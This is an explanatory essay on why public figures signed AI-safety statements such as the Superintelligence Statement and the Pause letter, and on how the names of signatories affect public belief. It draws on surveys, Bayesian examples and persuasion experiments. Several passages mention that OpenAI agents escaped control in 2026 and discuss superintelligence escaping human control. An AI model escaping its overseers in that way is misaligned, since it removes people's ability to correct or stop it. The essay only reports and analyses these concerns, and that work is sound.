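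One of the 11 principles is nearly the same as the Superintelligence Statement. The drafters of the principles wanted no development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it "can be done safely and controllably", and broad public consent. The October text changed "can" to "will", which is stricter because people may be able to do something safely and still do it carelessly. Benanti and the musician will.i.am, who signed the Statement, had helped to draft this earlier version, along with Hinton, Russell, Harari and Max Tegmark, whose institute published the Statement.

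Pope Leo XIV has given the Church a reason to speak about AI that doesn't depend on predicting catastrophe. In May 2026, he compared AI with the industrial upheaval that led Leo XIII to write about factory workers in 1891, when the Church "could not remain distant" (Leo XIV, 2026). A priest who accepts that comparison can feel obliged to speak about AI even if he thinks the extinction scenario is far-fetched.

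Bannon's religious objection is much harsher. In a winter 2025–26 interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he said that the Holy Spirit makes people the image of God and that the builders of AI are now trying to do this work themselves. He places AI within transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits. Joe Allen, a conservative writer on transhumanism, told Salon (2025) that Bannon wasn't speaking literally when he called technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but was much more literal about blasphemy.

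Beck also talks about religion. He told his audience that OpenAI's Sam Altman believes he is creating God. But according to Blaze Media, he urged them to sign the Statement by saying that losing control of our technology would be "the end of humanity". That is closer to the extinction argument than almost anything in the press release.

Robinson sees dignity as a matter of human rights and equality. She had also worked on existential threats before. She chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders, when it joined the Future of Life Institute in a February 2024 letter about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. The institute lists 2,672 signatures for the letter.

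### Security and distrust of the companies

Wolfsthal worked on nuclear weapons policy and treats AI much as an arms controller would treat any dangerous technology. He thinks nobody should release a system that could be smarter and faster than humanity and just as lethal until its developers know it can't escape human control. He also rejects the idea that the debate is between "doomers" and optimists. A person can accept his argument and still think escape is improbable, because military planners habitually prepare for what a weapon could do.

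Gordon-Levitt, by contrast, asks whether AI also needs to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and he says that this is what the companies really mean by superintelligence. The Statement means AI that outperforms all humans, and banning that would leave today's chatbots and advertising untouched. By his own account, then, he supported a ban on a future technology largely because he dislikes how the companies developing it behave now.

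People can dislike AI companies without disliking AI. Fortune (2025) pointed out that will.i.am has embraced AI in making music.

For Bannon, the issue is who governs. He asked his Blaze interviewer whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other allies of Donald Trump signed a letter asking the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. The letter also mentions bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and Bannon had already been warning his followers about job losses for more than a year. He has at least four reasons, though he tends to give only one or two in any one interview.

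The same is true of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. According to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), he talked in November 2025 about teenagers whose best friends are chatbots and about robot soldiers, which would let politicians start wars without worrying about casualties on their own side. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* covers a later interview, mostly about work and how people without jobs would feed their families. By September 2026 Sanders was warning that AI could escape human control. After the events of that summer, he may have changed his mind about what matters most, or he may have added the newest worry to the old ones.

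### The precautionary argument

Beall's statement is a compressed version of an argument that suits people who can't judge the technical case for themselves. When AI researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, he says, "prudence demands we listen". None of the nine quotations contains a probability, so the full argument has to be a reconstruction:

1. A lay person can't check the technical arguments, so she has to rely on people who can.
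2. Those people disagree. Suppose that some put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and others at 0.1%.
3. She has no good reason to trust one camp more, so she gives each half of her confidence: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%, or about 5%.
4. A one-in-twenty chance of losing everything is far too high, and nobody could repair the mistake afterwards.
5. Waiting has a cost, but people can stop waiting once they know more.
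6. So nobody should build superintelligence until the risk is much lower.

Much of the force comes from step 4. Bannon told Blaze that some things can be unwound and this one can't, and Prince Harry's "no second chance" is the same thought. (That the sum gives 5%, the same as the median answer in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, is a coincidence.)

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. A simple average depends almost entirely on the higher number. If the sceptics cut their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the average stays at about 5%, but if the worried camp goes from 10% to 20%, the average doubles. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which here is √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%. The simple average follows from probability theory if one camp understands the problem, the other doesn't, and she can't tell which is which. The geometric mean is more sensible if both camps are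 making rough guesses at the same quantity.

Giving each expert's estimate equal weight is also a choice. If nine experts in ten said 0.1% and one said 10%, the average would be 1.09%. A lay person who hears about the experts from a campaign may easily misjudge how many hold each view. The AI Impacts survey suggested, however, that worried researchers are not a tiny fringe. A harder problem is that experts often answer different questions. If one estimates the chance of extinction within ten years and another estimates the chance of losing control of AI at any time, the average of their numbers doesn't describe either.

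Defenders can accept a much lower probability of extinction and keep their conclusion, since even a 1% chance means an expected loss of 80 million of the world's eight billion people. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the Pause letter, argued that humanity shouldn't pursue powerful AI if it carries even a 1% chance of wiping everyone out. Critics answer that one could justify any policy this way by imagining a large enough disaster. That is a good objection to acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, but it is much weaker when the chance is one in a hundred.

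The argument depends more heavily on step 5. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, q the chance if everyone waits for better safety methods, L the loss and C the cost of waiting, measured in the same units as L. Waiting is worthwhile when

(p − q) × L > C

If waiting cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, it saves an expected 320 million lives. But if a less careful country builds the same system in the meantime, the risk could stay as high as 5%, and waiting would save nobody. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore still disagree about a ban.

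### Who should have to prove what

Under the Statement, development stays prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, so developers must persuade them first. Tegmark defended this on Beck's programme by comparing AI with medicine. Companies could sell drugs with little oversight until thalidomide, a sedative given to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects and governments tightened the rules. He called it "corporate welfare" to exempt AI companies from safety standards that apply everywhere else.

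Dean Ball, the policy writer who opposed the Statement, said his main difficulty was seeing how existing research would proceed if safety had to come first. Scientists learn how a system behaves partly by building it, so they might never be able to agree in advance that it is safe. The reply is that the Statement asks for broad agreement rather than proof. Regulators approve drugs after trials that leave some doubt, and researchers can study weaker systems.

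The comparison with drugs is imperfect, though. When a bad drug harms the volunteers in a trial, the trial stops, but a superintelligence that got out of control might not stay confined to its trial. This strengthens the case for caution and makes the condition harder to satisfy. Fry goes further and says that superintelligence would "by definition" be something we could neither understand nor control. That doesn't follow from the definition, which is about ability. But if he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, and his conditional prohibition would be permanent.

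Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths if it would have cured diseases sooner. Moore, Gordon-Levitt and Harari answer that specialised or controllable tools can provide the cures. This is the least examined claim in the press release. If the best medical research needs AI with very broad abilities, it will be hard to distinguish a useful tool from a forbidden system, and people who want both the cures and the ban will have to choose between them.

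Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't have a moratorium because China would overtake it. Answering Beck, Tegmark said that neither government wants to build something that takes power away from both, and that China's leaders value control above technological dominance. That could be true of leaders who believe superintelligence would escape their control, but a leader who thinks his own engineers can control it has no such reason to hold back.

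### What signers of the Pause letter told two students

The only interview study of signatories, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), was written for an MIT course and covers the Pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, choosing the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all those connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Most were technical people such as computer scientists and software executives, though a psychiatry professor, a philosopher and a business school professor also took part.

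Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The students report, without giving an exact count, that a large majority didn't agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

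The signatories interviewed all believed that AI was moving too fast and that a public letter would make people pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice, because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on the list to bring publicity. When the students asked the signatories what worried them, most mentioned jobs to some degree and many talked about misinformation, fraud or the power of a few companies, but very few brought up the environment.

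Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was tiny and had a strong selection bias. Three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute, and the interviews took place when critics were attacking the letter for its talk of doom, which may have encouraged signers to distance themselves from it. The study also cannot show why bishops or actors signed a different text two years later. It does show that even specialists signed a statement they thought was wrong in important ways, because they wanted its effect.

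People can also misread a very short text. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the CAIS statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He explained that he had been thinking about the comparison in the second half of the statement. He thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that spending as much effort on it as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

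Schneier's reading was understandable, because many people worry about pandemics without expecting one to kill everybody. His case is unusual mainly because he published a correction, and nobody knows how many other signers read the sentence as he did.

### Short texts and common knowledge

A short text gets more signatures because it contains fewer things to object to. Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of accepting any given claim, independently of the others. She would accept every claim in a ten-claim text only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In practice, someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the others, so the drop from 90% would be smaller.

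A statement can attract a wider range of signatories if they don't have to agree on the reasons for it. If the Superintelligence Statement had said that building superintelligence is blasphemous, Steve Bannon might have liked it more, but many scientists would not have signed. The preamble lists reasons ranging from lost jobs to extinction, but nobody has to accept all of them. Philosophers call this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule on the basis of different and even incompatible beliefs.

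Vardi's signature shows that a long text doesn't always deter people from signing. But a long text makes each signature harder to interpret, because readers can't tell which parts the signer believed.

The other motive is to create common knowledge that many people share a concern. In its preamble to the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement should help. If a hundred bishops all worry about AI, but each will speak out only if at least ten others do, all hundred stay silent. An organiser can collect their names in private and publish them on one day, so that nobody has to go first. The Future of Life Institute did roughly this with the Pause letter, gathering hundreds of names weeks before publication.

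A bishop can have a good reason to sign a text that she thinks governments will ignore, because her signature makes it easier for the next bishop to speak. Koppel said that he would do a lot to convince a single person to take the risks more seriously.

It is less certain whether people were keeping quiet. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, Americans guessed that more of their fellow citizens expected extinction within ten years than said so, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts for the general public. The theory could still be true within a profession. Bishops and admirals, for example, care what their peers think, but nobody seems to have polled either group.

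### Is the text too vague to guide policy?

The Superintelligence Statement leaves almost every practical question open, including which scientists have to agree, how many of them, and whose public has to support the work. Its preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's release says "most". A system could meet the second definition years before the first.

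Ball complained that the vagueness hides a choice between two bad options. In his view, if countries don't coordinate, one of them will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. If they do, he thinks they will need a global body with essentially unchecked power, which could also be terrible. He argued that people happily sign the general sentence, but that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

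Tegmark answered that campaigners were right to demand the abolition of child labour before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Others doubted that Ball's two options were the only ones, since governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe, and no world government enforces those bans.

The defenders are right that a statement of aims doesn't have to be a bill, and Ball is right that the hard part was still to come. Detailed proposals followed within a year, including the testing and approval that Bannon and his allies requested in May 2026 and a ban that Sanders announced in September. The two are very different, and nobody has shown that the Statement caused either.

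### People who declined

People have refused to sign for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for two decades, didn't sign the Pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, declined because he rejected its premise.

Zvi Mowshowitz also declined to sign the Pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed. At first he was glad it existed, but he later decided he had been wrong to be glad. He wrote that opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone who raised the risk, as if everyone who worried about it must have wanted that particular pause.

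So a missing name is weak evidence of how worried someone is. All of these people work on AI or write about it for a living, and they had an audience that wanted to hear their reasons. An actor or a bishop who turns down an invitation to sign has no particular need to announce it.

### Politicians from opposite sides

Politicians in Britain and the United States have also joined these campaigns. ControlAI, a campaign group that seeks support from British parliamentarians, wants countries to coordinate to prevent anyone from creating superintelligent AI. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, supports the campaign and, like Wolfsthal, cites security. He says that breakthrough technologies change the balance of power, and that superintelligence could be catastrophic or "even existential" if people develop it unsafely or misuse it. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia,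 signed the Superintelligence Statement for a milder reason. He said people won't get the benefits of AI unless they account for its risks.

Conservatives who signed in October 2025 were disagreeing with their own side. Trump's science adviser was dismissing existential risk at the time, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Transformer describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, so he is less likely to have signed to please his political friends. Bannon's case is less clear, because attacking technology billionaires could also help him, as a populist, keep his audience.

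The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 listed more complaints that left and right share. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the declaration's concern as companies replacing people in ever more roles while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. A trade unionist and a conservative pastor can both recognize this as something they already oppose.

Six months later, on 15 September, the institute brought Sanders and Bannon onto the same stage at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people came, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Attendees included Gordon-Levitt, the actor Ashley Judd, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders said that the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution. Bannon said that technology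 leaders had money and power but not the public's trust. He added, "We're not doomers," although he had told Blaze some months earlier that AI's builders were "summoning the demon". He may have been adjusting his words to a mixed audience.

Jon Stokes, who interviewed Bannon for Blaze, has a more cynical explanation for the alliance. He thinks both sides bring up water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken a small group of billionaires. Stokes is not neutral, since he co-founded an AI company and doesn't believe in superintelligence. But his theory explains why people who agree on so little else can share a platform, and Bannon openly said he expected AI to dominate the 2026 midterms.

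The two men want very different policies. Sanders promised a bill with the Texas Democrat Greg Casar to permanently ban superintelligent AI, and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. He has also called for breaking up companies such as OpenAI. Bannon wants the government to test and approve powerful models, restrict the flow of chips and knowledge to China, and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A treaty would require American and Chinese experts to check each other's work, which would be hard to arrange while the United States was removing Chinese researchers from its laboratories.

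## How the name on a warning affects belief

Few people can check whether superintelligence might kill everyone, so many will judge the claim partly by who makes it. Source credibility is an audience's judgment of a speaker's expertise and honesty. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reserves the term for speakers who seem to have both, but speakers often seem to have only one. People may think that the head of an AI company knows a great deal about AI but is not fully honest, or that a bishop is honest but knows nothing about AI.

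### Oppenheimer and Pravda

In the classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four current controversies and varied the name at the end of each. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said the same of Pravda.

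The researchers measured net opinion change, the percentage of cases in which students moved towards an article's conclusion minus the percentage in which they moved away. Net change was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones. The submarine article showed the widest gap, with 36% under Oppenheimer's name and zero under Pravda's. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist produced slightly more net change than Fortune magazine (17% to 13%), but with about 30 students per version, the difference could be chance. The name affected whether students accepted an argument, but they learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source.

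Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net opinion change falling to about 12% for the trusted names and rising to 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought this "sleeper effect" occurred because students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with the writer. They didn't expect it when people can't think of an issue without thinking of the speaker. If they were right, readers may still connect the extinction warning with Geoffrey Hinton long after they have forgotten which actors signed it.

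The main analysis used only 61 students. None of them read an article without a name on it, so the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name helped or Pravda's hurt. A campaign should add admired names if Oppenheimer's helped, but mainly avoid disliked ones if Pravda's hurt.

Speakers also seem more honest when they argue against their own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. The head of an AI company who warns about AI is in a somewhat similar position, because the warning could lead governments to regulate the company. But the warning also implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, and a listener who notices this has less reason to take it as a sign of honesty.

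### What a signature is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far a warning should move a careful reader:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the risk is serious ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the examples below are invented to show how the rule works, and they are not estimates of the real risk or of any real person's reliability.

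Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance that the risk is serious, and an expert has a 60% chance of warning if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. In 1,000 possible worlds, the risk is serious in 50, and the expert warns in 30 of those. The expert also warns in 285 of the other 950. The risk is therefore serious in 30 of the 315 worlds with a warning, so the reader's estimate rises from 5% to about 9.5%. The expert is twice as likely to warn when the risk is serious, so the warning doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19.

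Now suppose the person giving the warning profits from it and would warn half the time even if the risk weren't serious. The ratio drops to 1.2 (60 ÷ 50), and the reader's belief rises only from 5% to 5.9%. This person may know as much as the first expert and may even be sincere, but the warning is weaker evidence because they would give it almost as often if the risk weren't serious.

Warnings from ten independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the reader's probability from 5% to about 98%. Independence is a strong condition, requiring that, given the true state of the risk, one expert's warning doesn't make another's more likely. If all ten repeat a single analysis, they count as one expert, and the reader's probability should rise only to 9.5%.

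Even a slight suspicion of copying makes a big difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten are repeating one source and a 99% chance that they are independent. The combined ratio is then

(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) ÷ (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 4

and belief rises to 17% instead of 98%. Ten independent experts would all warn only 0.6% of the time even if the risk were serious, so a unanimous ten looks a lot like copying. The size of the drop depends on the invented 60% and 30%, and it would be smaller if experts nearly always warned about serious risks.

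The people who sign a real statement are only partly independent of one another. Struckman and Kupiec note that the Future of Life Institute personally asked the first few hundred experts to sign the Pause letter. People invited by the same organisation have probably read many of the same arguments, but they may still have judged those arguments for themselves, which gives their agreement some value as evidence.

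A list also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Suppose organisers invite ten independent experts, and six sign while four decline. Under the same assumptions, an expert declines 40% of the time if the risk is serious and 70% of the time if it isn't, so each refusal multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 0.57. A reader who starts at 5% and knows all ten answers would move to 26%, while a reader who sees only the six names would move to 77%. The insiders' letter of July 2026 deserves extra weight for this reason, because outsiders can at least estimate what share of each company's staff signed it. But employees who didn't sign may just have been busy or afraid of their employer.

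### A researcher, a company head, a bishop and an actor

An AI researcher comes closest to the ratio of 2 if she has studied the question herself, but many haven't. In Field's survey, most people with machine-learning experience knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the warnings. A researcher like that may be signing because she trusts colleagues whom the reader has already counted. Others sign for reasons that have little to do with whether the text is true. One computer scientist signed the Pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line. Signing for either reason moves the ratio towards 1, where a signature gives the reader no information.

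The head of an AI company may have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which should raise the ratio, but the commercial motive lowers it. The figure of 1.2 is invented, on the assumption that the motive matters more. A reader who thinks company leaders mostly lose by warning would pick a higher number.

A bishop usually signs because experts have already warned. For a reader who has taken those warnings into account, his signature adds only his judgment about whom to believe. If he would sign 50% of the time when the experts were right and 45% of the time when they were wrong, his signature would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that they are right from 9.5% to about 10.5%. But the Superintelligence Statement also makes a claim about what people ought to do. A reader who respects the bishop's moral judgment can reasonably give his signature much more weight on that question than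 on the probability of extinction.

An actor's signature adds about as little technical evidence as the bishop's, but it can reach people who have never heard the experts. Someone who reads the Superintelligence Statement because Stephen Fry signed it, and then notices Hinton's name, could reasonably raise their estimate from 5% to 9.5% because of Hinton's expertise. Fry's name also shows that respectable people can worry about AI in public. This isn't evidence about AI itself, but it may matter a good deal to someone who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

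### How Americans rate AI scientists

These examples depend on audiences trusting experts, and Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of 1,538 to 1,716 adults to rate scientists on 13 items. Answers run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people expect many of them. The table shows six of the items.

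| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

People rate AI scientists below other scientists, and the gap is larger for trustworthiness than for competence. AI scientists trail scientists in general by 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness, and they trail climate scientists by 0.18 and 0.65. But people rated the personal benefit of AI science about as highly as that of climate science. AI scientists' overall rating hardly changed between February 2024 and February 2025, although many more people had started using AI.

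The survey asked about AI scientists as a whole, so its results don't show that the public discounts their warnings. A respondent may have pictured engineers rushing out chatbots rather than Hinton. The researchers stress the very low score on unintended consequences, which is close to what the signatories complain about. Someone fully convinced by the CAIS statement might rate AI scientists worse as a result.

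The study found that opinions of AI scientists were less politically divided than opinions of climate scientists, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach both parties. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 17% for scientists in general, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists.

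Independence seems to make a warning more credible. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults in which 54% had a lot of or some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, the highest share for any group. The general public came next at 47%, ahead of state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). Non-specialist signatories may find it encouraging that the public came so close to scientists. But the question was about who should decide, and a person can want the public to decide without thinking that it knows much about the danger.

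The same list of names could also be more credible to some people than to others. Bryson Gillette asked Americans in autumn 2025 whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted sources. One person in five trusted nobody, rising to 26% among the adults who knew most about what AI can already do. The least knowledgeable group trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

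### Experiments that changed the messenger

Ratings show whom people say they trust. To test whether a name changes beliefs, researchers have to give different people the same message under different names, and a few have done so with messages about AI.

The best of these studies concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative message or nothing. The messages came from either a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100. The negative message lowered ratings by 28 points when a scientist delivered it and by 30 when a journalist did. The positive message raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest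 in AI-enabled fridges, and that single result could easily be chance.

This result may differ from Hovland and Weiss's because the two experiments compared very different names. Almost every Yale student trusted Oppenheimer and almost none trusted Pravda. Trust in scientists and journalists is much closer, and the journalist in the newer study was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions drew on scientific authority. A reasonable reading of both experiments is that the messenger matters little unless the audience trusts one source far more than another.

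Another experiment had a similar result, though it covered policies such as paying student athletes, not the dangers of AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports that the messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten points on average. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, and most participants believed the label. The underlying paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), complicates this result by reporting that the researchers had told the AI that wrote the messages to cite two expert sources and quote an expert in each. Everyone therefore read experts' opinions, whichever label they saw.

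Only one test here used the names of people who have warned about AI, and it was not randomised. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, with separate sessions for liberals and conservatives. In the first round, a pro-regulation script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

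For the second round, the firm replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's escaped agents. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks that had seemed like conjecture now seemed real to participants, including conservatives. But the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood. So the improvement can't all be credited to dropping the names. Still, the result suggests that a concrete event can persuade people who are unmoved by warnings from famous people.

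A Chinese experiment could show more directly how the messenger affects belief. The dataset *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers 635 adults who, in April 2026, each saw a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI, and it described either a visible or an invisible risk. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and how much their trust in AI and in science changed. The raw data are public, but no paper reporting the results seems to have appeared. With about 53 people for each of the 12 versions, the study could detect large differences between sources but might miss small ones.

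### Celebrities

No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when a celebrity warns about extinction from AI. The nearest evidence comes from general research on persuasion. In one experiment described by Rozenberg Quarterly, more people changed their minds when an opposing opinion came from the poet T. S. Eliot than when it came from a fellow student. Eliot was famous, but he was also an authority on literature. Few of the actors who signed in 2025 have comparable authority on AI, so the result is better evidence for Hinton's influence than for Kate Bush's.

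A likable speaker can persuade people without being an expert, but mainly when they aren't paying close attention. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker who gave either two arguments or six. Among readers who expected to discuss the same topic later, and so had a reason to think about it, six arguments were more persuasive than two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Readers who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability instead.

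AI ranks low among most voters' priorities, so many people who see a signatory list are probably in the second group. A popular actor might well sway them. But someone who agrees because she likes an actor may not have considered any reason for the warning, and another likable actor could sway her back. Chaiken's results also suggest that celebrities lose influence over people who start to take the subject seriously.

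People may find a warning more persuasive when it comes from someone in their own community. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on voters, dating back to the 1940s, which found that conversations with local opinion leaders were the main influence on how people made up their minds. A pastor who talks about AI with her congregation is closer to that kind of leader than a film star is. If the same is true of AI, the effect of the clergy's signatures may depend less on what the public thinks of bishops than on whether the signatures encourage local clergy to raise the subject.

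People can also easily mistake agreement with a message for the influence of the celebrity who delivered it. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about several quotations on AI, with the speakers' names removed. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against ordinary workers, and 38% with Altman's hopes for scientific progress. If the survey had included the names, a reader might have attributed the Pope's lead to his standing. Toscano and Stone didn't test a version with names, so nobody knows whether the Pope's name would have raised agreement above 60%.

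### Telling people that experts agree

Consensus messages are public statements of what share of experts accept a claim. They are common in climate communication. Under the gateway belief model used there, people who learn that scientists agree become more certain that the claim is true and may then change their other attitudes. The CAIS statement resembles such a message because many scientists signed a single sentence.

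The spread of estimates in the AI Impacts survey showed that researchers agree less about AI extinction than about climate change. An honest consensus message about AI would therefore have to make a weaker claim than climate campaigners can, for example that most researchers think the danger deserves attention. Field's survey offers some support for that claim. No published experiment appears to have tested how hearing it affects the public.

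One climate experiment suggests that people could accept such messages more readily if the messages explained the reasoning behind them. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, gave 1,435 people articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. One version explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, while another relied on the scientists' authority. Readers accepted the version with the explanation more readily, mainly because they felt less pressure to agree, but it didn't make them more willing to support climate policies.

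By this standard, the safety statements use the weaker kind of evidence. At 22 or 30 words, they are too short to explain how anyone knows that AI is dangerous, so they persuade almost entirely through the names of their signatories. Adding an explanation would probably help with distrustful readers, but it would also give potential signatories more to object to. Kim's result may not transfer fully, because climate scientists can show a century of measurements, while AI researchers are mostly arguing about systems that nobody has built. The escape of OpenAI's agents gave AI researchers a real event to point to, which may partly explain why it worked in the focus groups.

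### Party cues

A party cue is a sign of where a political party stands, and voters often use one instead of studying an issue. Kim reviews research on subjects other than AI, which found that both Democrats and Republicans accept messages more readily when members of their own party endorse them.

Party cues about AI were slow to develop. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, finds broad support from both parties for early AI policy, including some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of established party positions.

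Views of AI may be becoming more partisan. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans daily, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats starting in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Its author suggests that people may like powerful technology better when their own party is in charge. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose views of AI's economic effects were already divided along political lines. The researchers expect politicians to exploit the division. But in early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum still thought the government had done too little about AI.

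None of these studies randomly varied which party endorsed a warning, so they can't show that cues caused the differences. In an experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with a particular position on AI and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Voters for Donald Trump strongly favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and voters for Kamala Harris strongly favoured Democrats who would do the same. This measures how a position on AI affects support for a politician, but the organisers of a signatory list need to know whether a politician's endorsement changes support for the position.

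Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Superintelligence Statement. Bannon's name is a friendly cue to a conservative and a hostile one to a liberal, and Rice's is the reverse. The organisers presumably hope that readers will notice the friendly name, or conclude that an issue on which such people agree is not partisan. But readers could just as easily focus on the name they dislike, and the difference between Oppenheimer and Pravda suggests that strongly distrusted names can matter.

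### No one has tested the lists themselves

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to see a real safety statement with or without its signatories. Field randomly gave AI experts one of four passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But the passages differed in content as well as author, so the design can't isolate the effect of the name.

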